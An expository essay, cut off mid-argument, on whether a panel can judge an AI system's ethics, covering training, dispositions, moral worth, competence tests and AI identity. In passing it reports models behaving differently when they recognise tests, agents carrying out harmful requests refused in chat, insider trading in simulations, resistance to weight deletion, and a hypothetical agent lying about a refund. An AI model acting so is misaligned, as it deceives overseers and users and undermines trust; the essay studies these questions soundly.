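# Can a jury judge an AI system's ethics, and what would show that an AI has become good?

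## The question, and how AI systems come to behave as they do

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that has learned most of what it does from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. Many of these systems answer questions in plain language. A growing number also act for their users by searching the web, writing and running code, and buying things online.

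Anyone who gives an AI system a job has to decide how far to trust it, whether that is a clinic letting it draft replies to patients or a company giving it the password to its servers. They need to know how skilled the system is, but they also need some idea of how it will behave when nobody is looking or when a user asks for something harmful. Some people already say that the best models are good, in roughly the sense that a person is good.

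To examine an answer like that, we have to ask what is being judged, who is fit to judge it, and what evidence should persuade them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a statement of the character the company wants its Claude models to have, ties trust in any person or system to insight into their intentions and abilities, which can come from direct checks, a track record, or both. Most of us gain this insight into other people without noticing how, but with an AI system we have to work for it, starting with how the system is made.

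### From text prediction to agents

The core of the system is an AI model, a very large network of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand, and the numbers stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. In training, developers give the network an example, compare its output with the right one, and let an algorithm adjust the connections slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

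In pre-training, a language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires other abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some way to compute the product. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, it needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. A good predictor of human writing can therefore produce a great many human-like characters.

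At this point the model will continue any text, with no manner of its own. Developers can already use it as a crude assistant by giving it the transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's next line. One early method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request to set the tone. Post-training then turns this crude assistant into a product. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Many models also learn at this stage to write out their working before they answer.

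The result is a persona, a characteristic way of talking and behaving. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language companion to the longer paper, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose beliefs and values we can sensibly discuss while knowing that he is a character in a play. It is a separate question whether a model presents the same character in every conversation and from one version to the next.

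A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to tools through software called scaffolding. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train. The software passes the request to the model, which writes a command to open a timetable. The software runs the command and returns the timetable to the model as new text. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the agent has bought a ticket.

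This matters for judging the system because most moral tests of AI consist of questions put to the bare model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short paragraph saying that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. In the version an agent might meet at work, the input contains lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office chat and one cheerful email about an upgrade, with no explicit moral question or list of options. They also cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests when running as agents. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is reason enough not to assume that a verdict on the model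 also applies to the agent.

### Why nobody can write the values in

In an ordinary program, a rule such as "never reveal a customer's address" is written in the code, where an inspector can find it. A trained network has no line of code for such a rule, and whatever honesty or kindness it shows comes from a vast store of numbers acting together. Developers can write down what they want, train the network towards it, and examine the result.

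Some AI companies publish their descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec, which sets out whose instructions its models should follow when instructions conflict, what they must never do, and how they should behave by default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour, and gives four reasons why that behaviour can differ from the document. Training may lag behind a change in the document. Training may also teach the wrong thing by accident, and it can never cover every situation that users will produce. Finally, a model can give the right outputs in training for reasons that nobody intended, and then behave differently in a new situation.

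That last reason is the troublesome one for a moral judge, because the training record looks perfect until behaviour diverges. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who teaches a model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. Each answer looks caring, but the model may learn a general tendency to protect itself even when that is worse for the person it is talking to.

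OpenAI also measures the gap. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested several of the company's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in its Model Spec. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores don't measure how good the models are, because they give a trivial lapse of style the same weight as a serious lapse, and the prompts are everyday requests with no trickery and no agentic tasks. OpenAI needs such tests because it cannot write its values directly into a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young likewise argue that as long as no method reliably gives a system particular values, people have to find out empirically how it tends to behave. They add that nobody yet understands the inside of these networks well enough to learn this by examining them.

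### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the central distinction between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a propensity, which is what it *tends* to do. Philosophers would call a propensity a disposition. A disposition covers circumstances that have not arisen yet as well as those that have, so a list of past actions can be evidence of a disposition but is not itself one.

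A model may be able to do something, whether harmful or useful, and still not do it. It may know how to explain the making of a biological weapon and decline to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but assigns them badly because it leans towards one sex or age group. Harmlessness is therefore ambiguous. A system that has never helped anyone build a weapon may have lacked the knowledge, in which case its record is no evidence of restraint.

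There is a mathematical difference too. Test theory usually writes the chance of success at a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the task, and a fixes how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. With dispositions, too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves together:

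P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the disposition, and A scales the curve so that its peak, midway between the limits, is 1. They also make the curve steeper when the limits are close together. In one of their examples, about attitudes to risk, someone offers a system a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a system does badly if it is reckless enough to try for the $500 or timid enough to settle for the $10.

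Another of their examples bears directly on judging. A system biased towards red must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does. A judge who saw only choices like the second would clear a mildly biased system, even after reading the results correctly, because those situations could not reveal a mild bias.

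### What a jury is

A trial jury is a group of lay people who decide whether a particular accusation is true. Before the trial, the court questions possible jurors about any connection with the case and any bias. Then, as a California county court explains in *What is a Jury Trial?* (2021), lawyers argue for each side, a judge decides questions of law, and the jurors weigh the evidence, discuss it in private, and return a verdict. According to the United States federal courts' *Handbook for Trial Jurors*, the judge in a criminal case will tell jurors to presume the defendant innocent, and the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In civil cases, which are mostly about money, jurors commonly have to decide only which side is more probably right.

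Medieval English jurors had to inform themselves about the crime, often before anyone assembled them. A member of the public who chats with an AI system for a week and then rates its morals is in some ways more like them than like a modern juror, who hears only what the two sides present in court.

A jury for an AI system can be any of several kinds of panel. Ordinary people may rate a model's answers. Experts may set the standard, as when a team of AI researchers, psychologists and specialists in psychological measurement wrote the scoring guides that Romero and colleagues published for 28 dispositions, from risk aversion to benevolence. The jurors may also be AI models. Guo and Wolfe used GPT-5 Thinking to grade OpenAI's models. It received the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance would mean in that case, and gave a mark from 1 to 7. They took the median of five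 marks for each answer and counted a 6 or a 7 as compliance. Because all five marks came from the same model, this is more like asking one juror five times than asking five jurors. No one presented opposing arguments.

The larger difference is that a criminal jury judges an act, while a panel asked whether an AI model is good must judge its character and usually predict its behavior too. A jury can decide whether a defendant took money on a certain night without deciding whether the defendant is a good person.

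### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The likelihood ratio is the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

A colleague who finds a lost wallet and returns it may be honest, or may be an opportunist who behaves well only when it pays. If the wallet lay on the floor of a crowded office, an honest person might return it 99 times in 100, and an opportunist, with everyone watching, perhaps 90 times. An honest person is then only 1.1 times as likely as an opportunist to return it. If the wallet lay in an empty corridor, under a camera the colleague didn't know about, an honest person might return it 90 times in 100, since honest people are sometimes in a hurry, and an opportunist 15 times. The ratio is then 6.

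The ratio is used by multiplying it by the odds you gave beforehand. If you thought honesty and opportunism equally likely, seeing the colleague return the wallet in the crowded office raises your confidence in their honesty from 50% to about 52%, while seeing the same act in the corridor raises it to about 86%. Bad conduct can be strong evidence even in public. An honest person would keep the wallet in the crowded office once in 100 times and an opportunist ten times in 100, so if the colleague pockets it there, your confidence should drop from 50% to about 9%.

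Marks and colleagues reason similarly about how training affects a model's persona. Code with a hidden security flaw is evidence that its author is careless or malicious rather than competent and ethical, and models trained to write such code have gone on to express a wish to harm people. The same training does not have this broad effect when users openly ask for flawed code. An honest programmer would also write flawed code on request, so the code is then only weak evidence about its author's character.

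An AI system under test may resemble the colleague in the crowded office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. If a badly disposed model could recognise a test and would behave well for that reason, good behaviour in the test has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many times the testers repeat the test.

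## What it would mean for an AI to be good

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI agent when her parcel will arrive. The agent looks up the order, finds that the shop has charged her twice, tells her, and refunds the extra payment, which she hadn't noticed. People who say this was good of the agent could mean at least four different things.

Calling an AI system good could mean that it behaves in morally acceptable ways across a stated range of situations, whatever the reason. This is moral performance, and a judge can measure it. For example, if the system handles refunds for a shop, the judge can find all the customers the shop overcharged and count how many got their money back.

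They could mean that the agent is morally competent, meaning it can do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Here the main reason is that the money belongs to the customer. Counting refunds can't show this competence, since an agent that sent money to everybody who wrote in would also refund every overcharged customer who did. The judge has to change the facts and see how the agent responds. It should stop giving the refund if there was no double charge, but still give it if only the customer's name or spelling changes.

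They could mean that the agent deserves credit for this particular refund. Philosophers call this the moral worth of the act, and a judge can't assess it without evidence of why the agent did it. Competence doesn't guarantee moral worth, since a surgeon may understand exactly why a patient needs an operation and still perform it only for the fee.

Or they could mean that the agent has a good character, which is a lasting concern for what matters morally, strong enough that the agent keeps acting rightly when doing so requires sacrifice or the circumstances are new. One refund is very little evidence of good character. A judge would want to know what the agent would do when the shop was short of money and nobody was checking the accounts.

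### The honest shopkeeper

The standard example of the gap between acceptable behaviour and moral worth comes from Immanuel Kant. A grocer charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. As the philosopher Nomy Arpaly points out in *Moral Worth*, Kant never denies that the grocer does the right thing. He denies only that the grocer deserves credit for it. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian who judged acts by the happiness they produce, also held that a motive doesn't affect whether an act is right but greatly affects what we should think of the person.

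Arpaly argues that the profit motive would be flawed even if it were reliable. If some invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to right action, the grocer's honesty would still seem accidental, because what draws him to fair pricing has nothing to do with what makes it right. In the same way, it is an accident if somebody who reads *Lolita* for the scandal ends up reading a very good novel.

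Arpaly is asking who deserves praise, though, and a customer who only wants to avoid being cheated could shop safely in that world for life. In our world honesty sometimes stops being profitable, so even this customer has some reason to care about the grocer's motive, because it helps to predict whether he will cheat when that happens.

### What earns credit for a right act

Kant held that a right act has moral worth when the person does it from duty, that is, because it is right. This view is attractive because someone who cares whether their acts are right doesn't do the right thing by accident.

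Arpaly's first counterexample is Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He badly wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to do what is right. Ron acts from a sense of duty, but he deserves no credit, because Tamara's being Jewish isn't what makes it wrong to kill her. The second counterexample, Huckleberry Finn in Mark Twain's novel, is the opposite case. He believes, as everyone around him does, that helping the slave Jim to escape is theft, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he concludes that he is a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, he can't do it because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, which is the right reason not to turn him in, although Huck doesn't know that it is.

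Arpaly thinks a person deserves praise for a right act when they do it because of the features that make it right, and more praise the deeper the concern behind it. She compares someone who would keep giving to others through a severe depression, someone who gives as long as nothing much is troubling her, and someone who gives because a charity called while her credit card was within reach. All three may act for moral reasons, but some care more deeply than others.

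In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a closely related account, on which an act has moral worth when the person did it for the reasons that made it right. She argues for it without assuming any particular theory of right and wrong, and finds that it has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism. To illustrate, if visiting a friend in hospital is right because it adds to the total happiness in the world, then a woman who goes because her friend is lonely has not gone for the reason that makes the visit right.

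Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, remains closer to Kant, holding that an act has moral worth only if the person is concerned to do what is right and knows that the act is right. By this standard, Huckleberry's act has no moral worth, because he thinks he is doing wrong.

The choice between these accounts matters in practice for an AI model because its users can argue with it. Suppose a clever teacher persuades two people that morality requires something terrible that both have rightly refused to do. The one who cares about doing whatever is right will now do it, while the one who cares about the people it would hurt will still refuse, even though she now believes refusing is wrong. A model with millions of users will hear such arguments from some of them, which is a reason to want it to be like the second person. But someone who doesn't care about rightness as such also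 has less reason to listen when a good teacher shows her that her sympathies are misplaced.

### A shopkeeper trained by reward

Suppose developers trained the shop's agent by rewarding answers that customers rated highly. Refunds please customers, so this training would favour giving them. It doesn't follow that the agent gives refunds for the sake of ratings, as Kant's grocer is honest for the sake of profits. The reward explains how the network came to have its dispositions, but the network may not be pursuing the reward now. Natural selection favoured parents who cared for their children because such parents left more descendants, but a father sitting up with a sick child isn't trying to leave more descendants.

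Training might have produced an agent that does pursue ratings and refunds money when this will raise them. On every account above, its refunds have no moral worth, and it might not refund a customer who never leaves ratings. Or training might have produced a fixed habit of refunding whenever two equal charges appear. Arpaly says that soldiers' acts don't express courage if they are merely well drilled, however dependable they are. Similarly, refunds made from this habit wouldn't express a virtue. The habit would also wrongly refund a customer who had bought two of the same lamp on purpose.

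Training might instead have produced an agent that responds to the fact that the money is the customer's, however that fact is presented. Arpaly and Markovits would count this as the right sort of reason, even if the developers only wanted good reviews. Kant would set the stricter condition that the agent make the refund because it is right, and Sliwa would add that the agent must know that the refund is right. Like most people, a model that learned its ethics from human writing and human ratings would have that knowledge largely on other people's word.

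All these agents would have sent the same refund to the woman with the parcel. They would act differently only with the customer who leaves no ratings and the one who wanted two lamps, so a judge has to look for cases like those to decide whether an agent deserves credit.

### Performance and competence

Most tests of AI ethics have measured performance. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing competence instead. In UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher and co-author Joshua May objects to researchers crediting models with "moral expertise" for giving plausible advice, because nobody yet has tests for the capacity this phrase implies.

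The distinction comes from linguistics, where competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance is its use on a given occasion. We infer people's competence from their performance without much thought. If someone gives wise advice in case after case, we conclude that they understand what they are talking about. Haas and colleagues see three difficulties in drawing the same conclusion about a language model.

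The group describes what it calls the facsimile problem. A model has learned from published moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a sensible answer may be an imitation of somebody else's reasoning. The group therefore wants testers to write new cases in which guessing what the questioner wants to hear leads to the wrong answer. One of its own cases involves artificial insemination and family relationships so complicated that a memorised answer is unlikely to fit. The group also wants testers to present the same case in different forms, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

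Another difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral question at once, and their importance changes with the context. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it's fine if you are hiding a surprise party from her. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test would vary both kinds of detail and check that the AI's answer changes only when the details that matter change.

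The last difficulty is moral pluralism, which two accounts of the roadmap describe differently. According to UAB Reporter, morality varies across cultures and areas of life, and the group thinks the world may need to work together to write tests for particular cultures. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, locate the problem in the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no settled one of its own. Both problems exist, and they need different remedies. People's disagreements make it hard to decide which answers are correct, but even if everyone agreed, a model that shifts between perspectives might have no stable view to assess. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, accordingly want evaluators to put less weight on whether a model's verdict matches one presumed to be correct.

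May doesn't believe current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who has spent several years testing models, is much more impressed. Their views are closer than they sound, because Lazar divides competence into parts.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Moral competence is the part of it that deals with moral reasons. He distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons and so knowing which actions they support, from practical competence, which is being disposed to take those actions. Either can exist without the other. Some people know what they ought to do but aren't motivated to do it, while others, like Huckleberry Finn, are reliably kind but very bad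 at explaining their reasons.

Lazar thinks current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and he is increasingly confident that they can reason well about individual cases. But he acknowledges that his work has mostly concerned analytical competence, and that this may not be an especially promising route to practical competence. People who want to become better don't usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy. A judge who reads a model's excellent essay on honesty therefore learns something about its analytical competence, but little about whether it would keep the shop's accounts honestly.

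Lazar sets three conditions for moral character. The agent must understand enough to know right from wrong. Its dispositions must match what it represents as right closely enough that it acts on that knowledge. And its moral outlook must be coherent enough that the first two conditions still hold in situations unlike those it met in training. He puts most weight on coherence because a coherent outlook supports an agent's individual judgements, whereas current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question.

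*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) makes part of this precise. It treats an agent's behaviour as a policy, a function from situations to verdicts, and sets four conditions for calling it coherent. The verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes. As a single morally relevant quantity rises, the verdict may switch once but shouldn't switch back. The agent shouldn't choose almost at random. And it shouldn't choose an option when everyone affected prefers another one that those in authority have explicitly permitted. In one simulated job, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, at prices from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. A coherent agent may recommend the upgrade at every price, at none, or up to some limit, but it may not recommend it when it is cheap, hold back at a middling price,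 and recommend it again at half her pension. None of the nine leading models tested was coherent across all three scenarios.

Libert and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are only a minimum. An agent that recommended the upgrade to the confused pensioner at every price could meet them all and still be taking advantage of her. Coherence may be necessary for good character, but it is far from sufficient, and somebody still has to decide which coherent policies are good.

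Arpaly would add that steadiness can also mislead in the other direction. She thinks character depends on how deeply someone cares, and that regular behaviour is an unreliable sign of this. Steve, a teacher, hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. This speaks well of him if it comes from devotion to his students, but much less well if he would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Even people with real concern aren't very predictable. An activist who has given her life to global justice may take longer to return your book than a corrupt lawyer would. Lazar's notion of character is more useful for deciding what to entrust to an AI agent, because it is about how the agent would behave, while Arpaly's explains why we would admire the agent.

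Whether an AI counts as good also depends on how high a standard we set, so two juries could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was good. Because people disagree about morality, Lazar asks that a model's answers be well reasoned and fall within a socially acceptable range, not that the model find the one true answer. That range includes some fairly unpleasant outlooks, such as that of a libertarian whose morality amounts to little more than selfish non-interference. We tolerate such people, but Lazar doubts that we should settle for the same in a system much more powerful than any person. The alternative he describes, a machine built to serve one demanding conception of moral truth, ought to frighten everyone who holds a different one. He would rather have very powerful AI justify its actions as a liberal state should, in terms that the people under it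 can't reasonably reject.

### The argument that no AI can be good

Some philosophers think the whole inquiry rests on a mistake. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raised two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. One was that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, so a machine that works by following rules can't exercise it. This objection is weaker against language models, since developers don't write a model's conduct into it as rules. The other objection doesn't depend on how the machine is built. Its general form is as follows.

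1. An act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act, or having it stand out as important when deciding what to do.
3. Such attitudes belong only to beings with a conscious mind, and AI systems have none.
4. So AI systems don't act for reasons, and nothing they do has moral worth.
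5. A good agent is one whose right acts have moral worth. So no AI system can be good.

Purves and colleagues support the first step by asking us to imagine soldiers with bad motives or none. A racist who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred, troubles us even though he breaks no rule of war. So does a sociopath who feels nothing about the deaths. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. The shopkeeper example supports the same step, and I see little wrong with it as a claim about credit. Most of the dispute is over the second and third steps.

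A functionalist holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, whether it occurs in a brain or a computer. On this view, an agent acts for a reason if the right consideration guides what it does in the right way, and nothing more is needed. Huckleberry's case gives this view some support, since he never forms the belief that helping Jim is right and acts on his reason without reflecting on it. But Arpaly also says that if he had helped Jim through some blind mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he wouldn't have been acting for a reason. The functionalist therefore has to distinguish acting for a reason from acting by reflex, and flexibility is a plausible way to do so. An agent with a reason recognises the same consideration in unfamiliar forms, weighs it against others, and finds another way to act on it when the obvious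 one fails. The sceptic would still say that a system that did all this was only behaving as if it had reasons.

According to Freire and colleagues, there is no agreed theory of consciousness. Functionalists allow that a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. Others tie consciousness to living bodies, or to the particular causal powers of brains. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Most of these experts therefore agreed with the sceptic about the systems they knew, but many doubted that the same would be true of every future system. The sceptic's conclusion covers every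 possible AI, so it needs much more support than a claim about current systems would.

Sceptics sometimes focus on feeling instead. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, describe as plausible the worry that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, on which human moral decisions depend. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, observed that psychopaths, who lack some ordinary feelings, often misuse moral words. One prisoner, for example, said that he cared deeply for his mother and was looking forward to spending the money he had stolen from her. Novelli inferred that a machine that used moral language well would give us some evidence that it had feelings, and quoted a chatbot that used it very badly. Today's models use moral language very well, but this is weak evidence that they have feelings, because they learned the language from people who do,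 and we would expect them to be fluent either way. Lazar notes that if they judge well without feeling anything, that may be a problem for theories on which moral judgement depends on sentiment.

The argument from free choice is that nobody deserves credit for what they couldn't help doing, and a model's output follows from its training and its input. The usual reply is that our own choices may similarly follow from our genes and upbringing. Arpaly's account doesn't require an agent to have made itself good. She praises Huckleberry for his sympathies, though he did nothing to train them. Blame may also depend less on free choice than people suppose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because a useful military robot will sometimes make mistakes, it should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Blame would then have a purpose even if the robot couldn't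 have acted otherwise, although this doesn't show that the robot deserves it.

### Doing without "truly caring"

A behaviourist would drop the question of whether an AI system truly cares about people or only mimics caring, because we can't say what observation would settle it. Our sense that we are so different from the machine may come from seeing roughly how it works but not how we do. The behaviourist would instead discuss the rewards used in training, the values the network has learned to assign to outcomes, and the resulting behaviour. They would ask anyone who thinks caring differs from mimicry to name a situation in which the two would lead to different behaviour, so that the difference could be tested.

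I think this view is right about a system that would act exactly as a caring agent would in every possible circumstance. Whether that system truly cares makes no difference to anyone deciding whether to trust it. But I think the view is wrong about Kant's grocer, who would cheat if cheating became profitable. That makes him different from an honest man even if he is never tempted. Deception is the extreme case, and the behaviourist has to make an exception for it. A system that behaves well to hide other aims may look perfect for as long as anyone is watching, so a judge would have to look inside the network for whatever determines what it values. It is useful here to talk about what a system "really" values, provided this means something that would eventually show up in its conduct.

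### What a judge could still decide

If the sceptic is right that no AI system has the kind of mind that can earn moral credit, the shop's agent deserves no thanks for the refund. Purves and colleagues note that if a machine did something admirable, there might be nobody to praise, but they find this much less worrying than having nobody to blame. Some of the credit might go to the developers, whose motives can be judged in the ordinary way.

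A panel could still judge whether the agent's conduct was acceptable. It could change the facts of a case and check whether the agent's refund decisions depended on the considerations that matter, which is most of what Haas and colleagues want from a test of competence. It could also ask whether the agent would still behave well in a new setting or with a strong incentive to cheat, which is the core of good character in practice. The panel wouldn't need a theory of consciousness to do any of this. Even Purves and colleagues don't treat their objection as absolute, since they accept that a machine that made far fewer moral and practical mistakes than human soldiers might be the better choice overall.

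The grocer's customers needed to know whether he would give the right change to a stranger passing through town, whose good opinion was no use to him. They never had to decide whether he deserved praise.

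## Whether there is one stable agent to judge

A verdict on an AI agent's character assumes that the record belongs to one agent, and that this agent behaves consistently enough for us to predict what it will do next. The grocer's customers could assume both, because the man who gave correct change on Monday had the same memories and much the same habits on Friday. An AI agent that keeps a shop's accounts on Monday may have new instructions or a new version of its model by Friday, and on either day thousands of copies of it may be working at once.

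### Who the defendant might be

An assistant's "I" could refer to several things. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on identity in AI systems, lists the trained network, a single conversation, a persona, the network together with its tools and instructions, and a line of successive versions.

The trained network is the obvious candidate for the agent to judge because it is a definite object, but its conduct depends heavily on its instructions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small model accepted none of the harmful requests it was given when it had no special instructions, and 76% when it was instructed to be malicious. A judge who combined both sets of answers into one record would not be describing how the model behaves under either condition.

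The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the network itself. Nor can we be talking to a piece of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and that each server handles many conversations at once. "One running copy" therefore has to mean the model at work on one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

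Chalmers thinks the same individual continues when a service switches models partway through a conversation, for example to pass a hard question to a stronger model, because the new model takes over the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a model carries more from word to word than the text. When a Claude model had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line, and this representation steered the words leading up to "rabbit". A different model taking over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

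The bigger problem for a judge is that a running copy of an AI system doesn't last. Its whole record is one conversation, and it has usually stopped running before anyone decides whether to trust it.

People who call an assistant kind probably have its persona in mind, and there is some evidence that a persona is a definite thing inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin report that researchers had three models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to ghosts and demons. When a user kept asking a model about its own experience, the model drifted away from the assistant end until it described itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then altered the stored traces of the model's own earlier turns in such a conversation, pushing them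 back towards the assistant end. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the altered one always called itself a language model. They describe this result as preliminary.

If a model's persona changes in mid-conversation, a jury may no longer be judging the same agent. Phineas Gage was a responsible, well-liked railway worker until an iron rod went through the front of his brain. Afterwards he was impulsive and irreverent, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", yet we still count him as one man. A model whose persona shifts still has access to everything earlier in the conversation, much as Gage kept his memories. But Gage also kept his body, and a model has nothing as obvious connecting its earlier and later stages. This makes it more plausible to count one agent for each stable set of values. Beckmann and Butlin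 leave open whether a change of persona creates a new agent.

Asking an AI system what it is doesn't settle whether there is one stable agent to judge. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on several ideas of what "I" means, using 1,200 short dialogues for each idea that deliberately contained no preferences or value judgements. Models that learned to identify with their weights, the numbers in the network, became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. Before training, the models accepted an identical copy as the same self in fewer than 1% of answers. After training, this rose to 70% for models that identified with their weights and 80% for models that identified with their goal. A model's answers about what it is are poor evidence of where the agent's boundaries lie if 1,200 dialogues can change them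 this much, though its idea of itself does affect how it behaves.

### One lie and two versions

Suppose version 1 of the shop's agent tells a customer that it has sent her refund when it hasn't. The developer retrains it, and version 2 tells the truth in the same case. Whose lie was it, and has anyone improved?

If we are judging trained networks, only version 1 is responsible for the lie. Version 2 is a different network with a short, clean record. A more honest agent has replaced a less honest one, so no agent has improved. If we are judging running copies, only the copy that handled that conversation lied, and the other copies of version 1 running that afternoon were innocent.

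If we are judging a persona, we need to know which persona told the lie. If version 1 lied in its usual character, and version 2 has the same manner and most of the same values, we can reasonably say that one character has become more honest. But if the customer had talked version 1 into playing a swindler, the lie counts against the swindler. How easily a customer can draw out the swindler is still an important fact about the network.

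A product can improve when its developer fixes it, and the fix might be just a sentence added to the agent's instructions, without any retraining. A series of versions can also improve, like a newspaper that stops printing false stories under a new editor. The lie and the reform are then both part of the series' record.

We can choose among these answers according to what we need the record for. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article, distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each act of an AI to some human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. The customer who wants her money back needs only thin identity, because the same shop owes her the refund whichever version lied.

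Someone deciding whether to trust version 2 needs to predict how it will behave, and how much version 1's lie helps with that depends on how much of whatever produced it survived the retraining. If the developer retrained the agent only on refunds, the old lie may still be good evidence about what version 2 will tell customers about delivery dates. The same holds for good conduct, so a developer can't dismiss version 1's lies because the version number changed and still claim its million honest conversations for version 2.

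*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, discusses an account that treats AI systems of the same kind as the same individual if they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts. The account suits the purpose of judging an AI's ethics, but a judge can't start from it, because she would have to know how trustworthy two versions of a system were before she knew whether they shared a record.

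It is therefore most useful for a jury to judge a particular version of a model with particular instructions, tools and settings. Even a minor setting can matter. Libert and colleagues put models in a simulated job where they could trade illegally on inside information, and varied the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at a temperature of zero and in 53% at 0.6. Evidence from other versions and settings still counts, but it counts for less the more they differ from the one being judged.

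### The case against character in people

Even a defendant who is plainly one individual may have no character to judge. Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that this is true of most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out their argument, which starts from a demanding notion of a trait. A trait must be stable, appearing repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent, appearing in very different situations, including those that make it difficult. Someone who is honest about her taxes every year shows stability, but to show consistency she must also be honest at cards and with her husband.

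The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If most people had virtues such as compassion in this full sense, suitable experiments would show most people acting compassionately across varied situations.
2. The experiments don't show this.
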